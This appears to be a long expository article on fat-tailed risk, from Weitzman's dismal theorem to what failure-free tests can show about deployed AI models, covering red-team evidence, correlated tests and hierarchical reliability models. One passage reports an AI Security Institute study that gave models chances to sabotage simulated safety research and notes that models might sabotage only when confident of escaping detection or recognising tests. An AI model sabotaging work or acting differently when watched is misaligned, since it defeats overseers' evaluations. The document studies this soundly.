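In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) derived a power law through statistics instead of a regress. He modelled the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's as Y = μ + sZ, where Z is a random shock and s is a scale that isn't known exactly. The prior for s is proportional to s^(−k), a form that doesn't depend on the units of measurement. After updating on n past observations of Y and averaging over s, the density of Y far from its centre falls like |Y|^(−(n + k)).

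The shock doesn't have to be normal. It can even be bounded, because the bounds are unknown when the scale is unknown.

In the standard economic model, an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Its value is e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. As consumption falls towards zero, this value grows exponentially in |Y|, while the probability falls only as a power of |Y|. The expected value is therefore infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost anything today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future, however much data it has. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

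Weitzman didn't mean the infinity literally, and removed it by putting a floor under consumption, based on how much society values its own survival. He found that the answer then depends heavily on the floor. If society values its survival at a thousand times its current consumption, and η is 2, it would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe.

A later model is closer to the mathematics of failure rates. Weitzman (2012), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, supposes that once damage has passed some threshold x₀, the chance that it exceeds x is e^(−θ(x − x₀)). The unknown θ is the speed at which the tail thins out. If θ follows a gamma distribution with shape a and scale b, the average is

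(1 + b(x − x₀))^(−a).

Weitzman notes that the size of a loss and the time to a failure are mathematically interchangeable here, so this formula is the same as the one for the failure-free run. The far tail therefore depends mostly on the smallest values of θ, just as long failure-free runs depended mostly on the lowest failure rates.

Weitzman illustrates the model with a survey of 14 climate scientists, who gave upper estimates for eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The distance between each scientist's 25% and 5% levels implies a value of θ, and the distances ranged from 0.6 to 4°C. Fitting a gamma distribution to them treats the scientists as a sample of scientific opinion, which is open to dispute. If warming exceeds 4.5°C, the chance that it exceeds 10°C is 0.25% with a single average θ and 1.7% with the mixture. For 12°C, the chances are 0.03% and 0.66%.

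Much of that difference comes from keeping the average θ the same, which increases the expected warming. An exponential tail with the same expected warming as the mixture gives a 0.74% chance of exceeding 10°C. On that comparison, uncertainty about θ makes the event 2.3 times more likely, rather than seven times.

### Objections to the theorem

The climate scientist James Annan (2019), in *Marty Weitzman: Dismally Wrong*, objects that climate sensitivity is a fixed unknown number, so it is a category error to treat studies as samples from a distribution and estimate its width. Scientists learn about the number from imperfect observations, and the resulting uncertainty can have fat or thin tails depending on the errors in those observations.

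The objection shows that fat tails are not inevitable. Suppose ten thermometers measure the same fixed temperature. If their errors are normal and we know the typical size of those errors, our uncertainty about the temperature is also normal. If we have to estimate that size from the ten readings, we get a t distribution. So an unknown scale can come from the measurements even when the quantity itself is fixed. Annan acknowledges this, but says that scientists usually assess the errors of each study separately, often by judgement. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied to a different critic that the basic ideas mattered more than the particular mathematics, and that data reveal little about extremes outside the range of experience.

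Another objection, raised by Millner (2013) in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, is that a prior of the form s^(−k) already has a power-law tail, which is ultimately why the prediction has one. Using the principle of maximum entropy, a different rule for expressing ignorance, gives an exponential prior and so removes the power law. Weitzman had acknowledged that a prior falling faster than any power of s could undo the result, but argued that the answer would then depend on the details of that prior.

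An exponential prior on the scale doesn't remove the infinity. For a normal shock with a known scale s, the expected value of e^(−ηY) is proportional to e^(η²s²/2). Averaging this over s gives infinity unless the probability of a large s falls at least about as fast as e^(−η²s²/2), and both exponential and lognormal priors fall much more slowly. The dismal theorem therefore doesn't need a power law, so critics who remove the power law haven't necessarily avoided its conclusion.

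A third line of criticism concerns how the theorem values catastrophe. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't cover a wide range of uncertain situations. One condition is that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Millner tries a smooth alternative utility function that keeps this value finite. In an example where Y has a very fat tail, the infinite price becomes finite and is close to one for some plausible settings, but changing one parameter of the function from 0.001 to 1 changes the price by a factor of about 10⁸. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus's own climate models use the same kind of utility function as the theorem, so their conclusions depend on it too.

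Millner also reviews two criticisms that do not concern the value function. Some economists noted that an infinite price for the first tiny transfer to the future means only that society should transfer something, and that the best amount can be moderate. Millner answers that this assumes a guaranteed way to transfer wealth to the future, which may not exist if climate change can destroy that wealth. Others argued that physics limits how much the planet can warm by any given date. Millner accepts that warming may be bounded but replies that consumption could still fall to zero at some temperature within the bound. Millner concludes that both criticisms are valid for the original model but fail once the model is extended. Only the criticism of the value function succeeds, and it does not settle how bad a catastrophe should be considered.

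*Testing the dismal theorem* provides some evidence on how often the theorem's conditions hold. It estimates how heavy the tails are in the climate-damage estimates of three widely used economic models. Two of the models don't support the theorem, and the third does with enough weight on the distant future. Previously published estimates offer qualified support for the theorem.

The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks such tests can't resolve the main disagreement between Weitzman and Nordhaus. According to Dethier's *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, both regard the worst outcomes as very unlikely and agree that nobody knows how unlikely, but they disagree about whether an analysis should include outcomes whose probabilities nobody can determine. That is a choice of method, and practical and ethical considerations can bear on it.

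### Failure rates have a limit, but harm may not

Because a failure rate can't exceed one, no number of layers can give it a true power-law tail or an infinite average.

Layers of doubt don't change the chance that a single use fails, as long as they keep the average rate the same. Suppose the estimated rate is 1 in 100,000, and each layer raises or lowers it by 10% with equal probability. The chance that the next use fails is the average of the possible rates, which is still 1 in 100,000 after any number of layers. Taleb's example of an event with an estimated probability of zero is different because doubt can only raise the average. A developer who sees no failures in a test and reports a rate of zero makes the mistake described in that example.

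When many uses share the rate, its whole distribution matters, and the count models apply. Layers of uncertainty also matter when someone calculates the failure rate from another uncertain quantity. Suppose a monitor gives each output a danger score, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and scores above 5 count as failures. If the standard deviation is instead equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is still 1, but the predicted failure rate is 750 times higher. Forecasts that extend a fitted tail from test inputs to rarer deployment inputs can go wrong in this way.

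Annan's objection applies strongly to ordinary pass/fail tests. Under given conditions of use, a model's failure rate is a fixed unknown number, and a pass/fail test has no unknown error size if the scoring is reliable. If the model passes all n independent tests, failure rates far above 1/n become exponentially unlikely compared with lower ones, and Student's t distribution does not arise. This result holds only for the conditions tested, so the failure rate could still be much higher if the model is used differently in deployment.

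Harm has no such obvious cap. If the sizes of harms have an unknown scale, the reasoning behind the t distribution applies to them, at least up to some very large limit. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the possible catastrophes to which the theorem might apply, alongside pandemics and nuclear proliferation, but he considered climate change more worrying. He also noted that fat tails matter less when a risk can affect only a small part of what someone owns. If a support chatbot can issue refunds of at most $100, the direct financial loss from each refund is capped at that amount, whatever anyone believes about the chatbot's failure rate. An agent with access to a company's whole network has a much higher limit that is harder to estimate.

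Setting a maximum on harm makes the expected harm finite, but the expected harm may then depend on that maximum. Suppose the smallest harm has size 1 and the chance that a failure does more harm than x is x^(−a), up to the maximum. With a = 2, the expected harm is about 2 whether the maximum is a million or ten billion. With a = 1, it rises from 15 to 24 over the same range. With a = 0.5, the heaviest of these tails, it rises from about 2,000 to about 200,000, so the analyst's choice of maximum nearly determines the estimate.

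### Keeping the mean or keeping the median

People often express uncertainty about a small rate as a factor, such as "one in 100,000, give or take a factor of ten". A natural way to model this is a lognormal distribution whose standard deviation is one factor of ten. The rate then has about a 68% chance of being between one in a million and one in 10,000. Its median is one in 100,000, but its mean is higher, because a rate ten times too high adds far more to the average than a rate ten times too low takes away. If v is the variance of the natural logarithm of the rate,

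mean / median = e^(v/2).

For one factor of ten, v is (ln 10)², or about 5.3, and the mean is about 14 times the median. For a factor of two, the mean is only 1.27 times the median.

The effect of adding uncertainty depends on whether the mean or the median stays fixed, as with the gamma distribution earlier. The table starts from a known rate of 1 in 100,000 and adds uncertainty of a factor of ten, with all uses sharing the same rate.

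| Quantity | Rate known | Uncertain, same mean | Uncertain, same median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Median rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least one failure in 10,000 uses | 9.5% | 5% | 25% |
| At least one failure in a million uses | 99.995% | 53% | 87% |
| At least 100 failures in a million uses | less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 1.6% | 16% |

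For 10,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure roughly halves if the mean stays the same and more than doubles if the median stays the same. For a million uses, that chance falls in both cases, because a failure was already almost certain at the original rate. The chance of a hundred failures rises in both cases, but it is ten times higher if the median stays the same than if the mean does.

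The right comparison depends on where the original number came from. Someone who says "give or take a factor of ten" probably means the rate is as likely to be above the number as below it, which makes the number a median. A count of failures divided by the number of uses in a representative sample is closer to a mean, because its average over many such samples is the true rate.

It is easy to switch by accident between fixing the mean precision and fixing its median. In Taleb and Cirillo's derivation, each error on the precision has mean zero, which keeps the mean precision at its estimate. They then approximate log(1 + ε) as ε, and the resulting lognormal distribution keeps the median at the estimate instead. With error variances that sum to 0.25, this raises the mean precision by 13%, but the increase grows quickly as the uncertainty widens.

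When the uncertainty is very wide, capping failure rates at one greatly lowers the mean. If the median rate is 1 in 100,000 and the standard deviation is a factor of a hundred, the formula gives a mean 40,000 times the median, or 40%. But the lognormal distribution puts a 0.6% probability on rates above one, which are impossible. Replacing those rates with one lowers the mean to 1.3%, still about 1,300 times the median.

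## What a test with no failures says about deployment

A developer who finds no serious failures in 1,000 prompts needs a better forecast for the next million uses than a failure rate of zero. The two standard methods are to put an upper limit on the failure rate, which requires no prior, and to average over all the rates that the test leaves possible, which requires one. When the deployment is much larger than the test, that average can depend far more on the choice of prior than on the clean result.

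### The rule of three

To find an upper limit on the failure rate p, set the chance of n clean tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5%. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%.

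*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The upper limit ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The approximation is good even for small samples, since for 20 patients it gives 15% and the exact figure is 14%.

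The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests. If a model's true failure rate is above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests will show no failures. The 95% doesn't mean that a particular model that passed has a 95% chance of being below the limit. If every model a company made failed once in 200 uses, about 1 in 150 would pass a test of 1,000 prompts, and the limit would be wrong for every one that passed.

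The rule also limits the failure rate, not the number of future failures. In another sample of the same size, three is the upper limit on the expected number of failures, and the actual number can be higher by chance. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, correct the common misreading of three as a limit on the actual number. If all failure rates were equally likely before the test, the chance of exactly k failures in the next n uses is 1/2^(k + 1). The chance of three or fewer is then 93.75%, so a 95% limit has to allow four, and Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "rule of four".

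After 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the expected number of failures in a million uses is about 3,000. But the rule doesn't give the probability of any particular number of failures in deployment, including zero.

### How the prior decides the forecast

To get such a probability, start with a prior for the failure rate. A convenient choice is the beta distribution with parameters a and 1, under which the probability that the rate is below x is simply xᵃ. Its density is a · p^(a − 1). Multiplying by (1 − p)ⁿ for the clean test gives a posterior that is a beta distribution with parameters a and n + 1. Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over that posterior gives the chance that the next N uses are also clean:

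Γ(n + N + 1) · Γ(n + a + 1) / [Γ(n + 1) · Γ(n + N + a + 1)] ≈ (n/(n + N))ᵃ.

This is the same power law as for failure-free runs, with the number of clean tests replacing the gamma distribution's β. The table shows three priors for a test of 1,000 and a deployment of a million.

| a | Chance, before the test, that the rate is below 1 in a million | 95th percentile of the rate after the test | Expected failures in a million uses | Chance of no failures in a million uses |
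|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 335 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 in 520 | 500 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 1 in 300,000 | 10 | 93% |

All three rows use the same test result of no failures, but the probability of a deployment without failures ranges from near zero in the first row to very high in the last.

With a = 1, every rate between zero and one is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that the model fails more than half the time. Hardly anyone believes that about a serious failure in a model that is close to release. With a = 0.5, low rates are more likely, but there is still a 29% chance that the model fails more than half the time. Someone who chooses a = 0.01 is nearly convinced that the model is perfect, because half of the prior probability lies below a rate of about 1 in 10³⁰. The remaining doubt still matters because, although there is only a 7% chance of any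 failures in a million uses, the average number is about 150 if there are any.

The clean test does count against the uniform prior, which gave a clean result a 0.1% chance, compared with 93% under the prior with a = 0.01. But this difference comes mostly from high failure rates, which the uniform prior makes likely and the test makes very unlikely. If both priors had been limited to rates below 1 in 1,000 before the test, with their shapes unchanged in that range, they would have given a clean result chances of 63% and 99%. The result would then favour the a = 0.01 prior by a factor of only 1.6, and the forecasts of a clean deployment after a clean test would still be 0.16% and 94%. The test can't settle this disagreement because a clean result is almost certain at any very low rate, whether that rate would produce ten failures in a million uses or practically none.

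A prior that expresses no information doesn't solve the problem either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, examine a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. Statisticians have proposed several "noninformative" priors for such cases. The 95th percentile of the reaction rate ranges from 1.8% down to practically zero, depending on which one the analyst uses. These priors also put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for a drug.

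Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they use that as the prior mean for the new one, with a 95% chance that its rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the 95th percentile is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three. This estimate is sensible if the new agent resembles the old one, but 167 patients are too few to establish that.

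They also warn that an upper limit on a rate isn't always the cautious choice, because it can make a danger look smaller. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the posterior mean instead, with a prior based on expert advice, gives 5.3%.

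### The earlier argument about aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem with safety-critical software decades ago. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in civil aircraft to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined what evidence could show that software met such a standard.

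They gave the failure rate per hour a gamma prior with parameters a and b. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

If all rates are equally likely beforehand, this probability becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). Software that passes a test with no failures then has an even chance of running without failure for as long as the test lasted. A tester with no other information who wanted an even chance of a billion hours without failure would have to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

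A stronger prior shortens the test, but the conclusion then comes mostly from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who tests software for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running a million more without failure. One prior that allows this conclusion has a = 0.11 and b = 837. Under that prior, the chance of a million clean hours was already 46% before the test, and the test only raises it to 50%. The other priors they consider have the same problem.

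They then looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. A company's past successes provide only limited support. If a development method has worked in all of ten earlier projects, and we knew nothing about it before those projects, the chance that it works in the next one is 11/12, or about 92%. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Combining a good development record with a test with no failures gives more confidence than either alone, but they didn't expect a dramatic improvement.

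Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They therefore rejected a common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed numerical limit.

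### How far a clean test should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an elevated failure rate p₁. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate p₀, which is half as high in most of the examples. The likelihood ratio of a clean test is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

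[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the odds of elevated risk before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged, which means the test result gave no evidence about whether the risk is elevated.

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 0.001 and 0.0005, a run with no failures has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower their estimate of the chance of elevated risk from 50% to 44%. The evidence would still be weak if the lower rate were zero, with a ratio of 0.59.

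Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of an evaluation as the largest factor by which a single result can change these odds within a given testing budget. The strongest possible evidence of safety is a run with no failures on the largest test the budget allows. Relabelling the same results or combining them differently can't raise the ceiling, but a more sensitive grader can, because it detects failures the old one missed and so makes a clean result more surprising.

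The number of failure-free trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. Kaur calculates the following requirements, assuming the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

| Effect on the odds of elevated risk | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divided by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divided by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

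The last row would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

If developers can afford at most 100,000 independent trials, a test with no failures can halve the odds that a system has the elevated failure rate only when that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below this boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. But the 100,000 limit is an assumption about budgets, and ten million trials would lower the boundary a hundredfold. Halving the odds is also a weak standard for a catastrophic failure. The analysis still depends on the prior, which supplies the starting odds and the two rates to compare.

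Kaur also works out when a clean run is as strong a piece of evidence as a run with exactly one failure. With 520 prompts and rates that differ by a factor of two, the two are equal when the elevated rate is about 1 in 750. For rarer failures, the single failure is stronger evidence. At an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, it multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 1.54. For very rare failures, that factor approaches two, and a clean run barely changes the odds.

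A clean run is stronger evidence when the failures being tested for are more common. If the elevated rate is 1%, the expected number of failures in 520 prompts is 5.2 under the elevated-rate hypothesis and 2.6 under the safer one. Even a single failure would favor the safer hypothesis, though less strongly than no failures, because one is below both averages. If the question is instead whether the model *can* produce the harmful output, one reproducible example practically settles it, and a clean run provides almost no evidence.

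In an audit of eight evaluation suites, seven have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the same assurance takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100. A model with that lower failure rate would have a 59% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

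Comparing two models is harder. If one fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, the suites' chances of detecting the difference range from 15% to 59%. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. These calculations use only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed failure rates, so they reflect the suites' size, not their quality. One suite, XSTest, contributes 250 safe prompts, which test how often models refuse harmless requests.

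### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A clean result is informative only if an unsafe model would probably have failed. Running more prompts makes failure more likely, but so does a better way of provoking it. Kaur writes q₁ for the chance that a testing procedure provokes a failure in an unsafe model and q₀ for the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. Each clean run of the procedure then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

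(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If we instead used passive prompts, with failure rates of 0.001 for unsafe models and 0.0005 for acceptable ones, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds by the same factor.

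In the bag-of-coins example, a thousand clean tosses lowered the chance of having the bad coin only from 9.1% to 8.3%. One clean result from a test with the expert team's success rates would lower it to 1.1%, as would about 22,000 clean tosses.

A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough. If the attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five separate failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failed campaign by the first team. If they would succeed equally often against both, their failure provides none. Red-teaming reports usually give only how often attacks succeeded, which is half of what the calculation needs. All of these percentages are Kaur's illustrations. Real ones are hard to obtain because estimating q₁ requires a model known to have the dangerous capability or tendency, and estimating q₀ requires one known to be acceptable.

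When an expert sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. Treating it as a hundred would greatly exaggerate how much evidence a result with no failures provides.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute found no confirmed sabotage in a test of four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this result is hard to weigh as evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they asked the models to help with simulated AI safety research and gave them opportunities to sabotage it. An automated grader flagged a few transcripts, but every one in the sample that people reviewed was a false alarm. Without a confirmed case of sabotage, the grader was hard to tune. The researchers acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of escaping detection, and models can sometimes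 recognise tests. Turning the result into a likelihood ratio would require knowing how often these scenarios expose a model that does tend to sabotage research.

A highly discriminating test can show that a model probably lacks a dangerous tendency, but it doesn't directly predict how many failures will occur. If the tendency is present, that number still depends on how often real users trigger it.

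### If the tests are related or the inputs differ

The rule of three and the posterior both assume that the trials are independent. But benchmark writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that handles one variant is likely to handle the others, so these prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results, a benchmark provides as much information as independent prompts numbering about 29% of its size. By this approximation, the upper limit on the failure rate for AdvBench's 520 prompts would rise from about 0.6% to 2%.

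Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were judged harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the published figures don't include the per-response rate that matters to them.

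With stronger correlation, extra tests can become worthless. Salako and Zhao use a model in which each test fails with probability x, but the chance of failure right after another failure is λ. The probability of n clean tests is

(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals x, the tests are independent. If x is 1 in 1,000 and λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs averaging ten, the chance of 1,000 tests with no failures is 90%, compared with 37% if the tests were independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the chance of no failures is 99.9% for any number of tests.

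An assessor who thinks such correlation is possible can lose confidence as clean tests accumulate. Salako and Zhao show this for an assessor with a 5% suspicion of positive correlation, using the worst-case prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean record starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or the grader is broken rather than that the system is good. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, finds that a record with no failures can give less confidence than one with some, though in other cases assuming independence makes little difference.

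Missed failures limit confidence even when the tests are independent. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If nobody knows how many failures the grader misses, more testing may not help. *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, 1992) shows that testing can't always give the desired confidence in a limit without very strong assumptions about error detection. Suppose a model is equally likely to be flawless or to have an unacceptable failure rate, and there is a separate 5% chance that the grader can't recognise the failure. However many clean tests follow, the chance that the model is flawless can't rise above about 95%.

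The other main assumption is that the test inputs match those in deployment. If the two can differ without restriction, a test with no failures places no limit on the deployment failure rate, because all the failures could come from inputs that are common in deployment and almost absent from the test. A weaker limit holds if no input is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployment failure rate is then at most c times the underlying test failure rate, and the rule of three gives a limit of 3c/n. No finite c exists if deployment includes a kind of input that the test can never include.

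Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries to chat models. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another but less than 0.06 to the real queries. So the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, and their designers never intended them to. They may still resemble the prompts of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to check this against.

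## Hierarchical models and cautious priors for AI evaluations

When a model passes every test, the forecast for its deployment depends mostly on the prior. A hierarchical model can base that prior partly on results from related tasks. Conservative Bayesian inference is a more cautious approach, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

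### Borrowing from related tasks

Suppose a developer tests a model on ten categories of harmful request, and some categories have far fewer prompts than others. If the developer estimates each category's failure rate only from its own results, the estimates for the small categories will be very noisy. Combining all the results into a single rate removes this noise but also hides any real differences between categories. Partial pooling is a compromise that treats the categories' failure rates as draws from one shared beta distribution.

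Let m be the mean of that distribution and ν its strength, which acts like a number of extra trials with a failure rate of m. If k of a category's n prompts produce a failure, its estimated failure rate is

(k + νm)/(n + ν).

This is an average of the category's own rate, k/n, and the shared mean, with weights n and ν. The table shows the effect when the shared mean is 0.1%.

| Failures in the category | Own rate | Weak pooling (ν = 10) | Strong pooling (ν = 200) |
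|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| 1 of 50 | 2% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 3 of 50 | 6% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 100 of 2,000 | 5% | 5% | 4.6% |

Strong pooling helps if the category resembles the others. If ten categories all have a true failure rate of 0.1% and 50 prompts each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a failure. That category's observed failure rate would then be at least 2%, twenty times the true rate, and pooling corrects most of the error.

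But if the category's true rate is 6%, pooling hides most of the risk, because it turns three failures in 50 prompts into an estimate of 1.3%. The first row is more worrying, since five prompts are hardly a test. On their own, five prompts without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 45% on the failure rate. With strong pooling, the 95th percentile is 0.5%, and that low figure comes almost entirely from the other categories.

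A full hierarchical model also treats m and ν as uncertain and estimates them from the data. If ten equally tested categories have equal failure rates and three failures occur, there is only a 1% chance that all three fall in the same category. Seeing that pattern is therefore evidence that the categories differ, which weakens the pooling. A single failure can't form such a pattern, so when failures are rare, the prior for ν largely determines how strongly the categories are pooled.

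The choice of ν also determines the estimated risk from an untested category. With a mean of 0.1%, the chance that a new category has a failure rate above 10% is about 1 in 450 if ν is 10, but less than 1 in 10 billion if ν is 200. A few tests without failures can't show whether the much thinner tail under strong pooling is right. Developers can at least report each category's own results beside the pooled estimate, so readers can see where the two differ.

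In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published HiBayES, a framework that applies partial pooling to AI evaluations. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that HiBayES fits hierarchical regression models to evaluation results grouped into domains and subdomains, and gives a full posterior distribution instead of a single score. However, its priors are non-informative, so they leave out what an assessor already knows. It also has no explicit operational profile, so in effect it assumes that the test questions represent actual use.

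### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed HIP-LLM to fill these gaps. It divides a language model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It counts successes, so the failure rate is one minus the success rate. If θ is the success rate in one subdomain, the model for that subdomain is

successes in N trials ~ Binomial(N, θ)

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

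μ ~ Beta(a, b), ν ~ Gamma(c, d).

All subdomains in a domain share μ and ν, so results in one subdomain affect the estimates for the others. Each domain has its own μ and ν, so results in one domain don't affect the estimates for another. The justification is that coding and legal work, for example, rely on different skills.

Assuming that domains are independent could understate the uncertainty about the whole system. If two domains have equal weight and equally uncertain success rates, this assumption makes the standard deviation of their average about 30% smaller than if the rates rose and fell together. A flaw in training, for example, could lower both rates at once. Users who suspect such a link can group the two domains under a larger one, so that results from each inform the estimate for the other.

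HIP-LLM then uses the operational profile to average the success rates, weighting each subdomain by its share of use within its domain and each domain by its share of overall use. This gives an overall success rate p, and the chance that the next n tasks all succeed is pⁿ. Because each task is a fresh draw from the profile, differences between subdomains affect this chance only through p. Uncertainty about p affects all n tasks together.

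The assessor can give ranges for a, b, c and d instead of exact values. They might think that the success rate on reasoning tasks is between 80% and 90%, with confidence equivalent to having seen 30 to 100 earlier results. HIP-LLM would translate this into a range of 24 to 90 for a and 3 to 20 for b. It allows every combination within these ranges, so the set includes some priors that the assessor doesn't believe. For example, a = 24 with b = 20 implies an expected success rate of 55%.

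Each prior in the set leads to its own posterior. For every possible success rate, HIP-LLM reports the highest and lowest posterior probability that the true rate is below it. These bounds form a band called the posterior envelope. The width of the band shows how much the posterior depends on the choice of prior, and the slope of its edges shows the uncertainty that remains under any one prior.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. The coding domain consisted of basic Python problems from MBPP and data-science problems from DS-1000. The reasoning domain consisted of reading-comprehension questions, yes/no from BoolQ and multiple-choice from RACE-H. They had no records of real use, so they weighted each part by the size of its dataset, which made reasoning 85% of assumed use and coding 15%.

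GPT-4o's listed scores are 91% on BoolQ and 55% on RACE-H. In the earlier example, which used these scores, reversing the mix of questions tripled its error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 90% and 84%, so it is much less sensitive to the mix. Raising the share of RACE-H questions from 10% to 90% of reasoning tasks lowers its success rate only from 89% to 85%.

The comparison between models is less reliable. The table of scores ranks Haiku 3.5 first on RACE-H and GPT-4o last, which contradicts the published description of the posterior curves, where Haiku is last and GPT-4o second. The effect of the weights follows from simple arithmetic, so it holds for any model with such uneven scores, whether or not GPT-4o was one.

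The average predicted success rates for a single future task were about 80% to 87%. If we knew those rates exactly, the chance of ten successes in a row would be only 11% to 25%. The range of predicted probabilities for a failure-free run was widest at around six tasks and then narrowed, because a long run was very unlikely under every prior in the set.

When failures are rare, the envelope can stay wide for much longer. After 1,000 clean tests, an envelope covering the three priors compared earlier would put the probability of a million clean uses between 0.1% and 93%. That range would accurately show how much the priors disagree, but it wouldn't help a developer decide whether to release the model.

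In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6%, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared HIP-LLM with other methods on 1,900 trials. With the correct usage weights, estimating each subdomain separately gave an overall rate of 57.8%, and HiBayES gave 57.5%. They note that pooling can add bias when data are scarce, though the difference between these two estimates is small. Depending on the prior, HIP-LLM's median ranged from 57.4%, further from the true rate than both other estimates, to 58.2%, closer than both.

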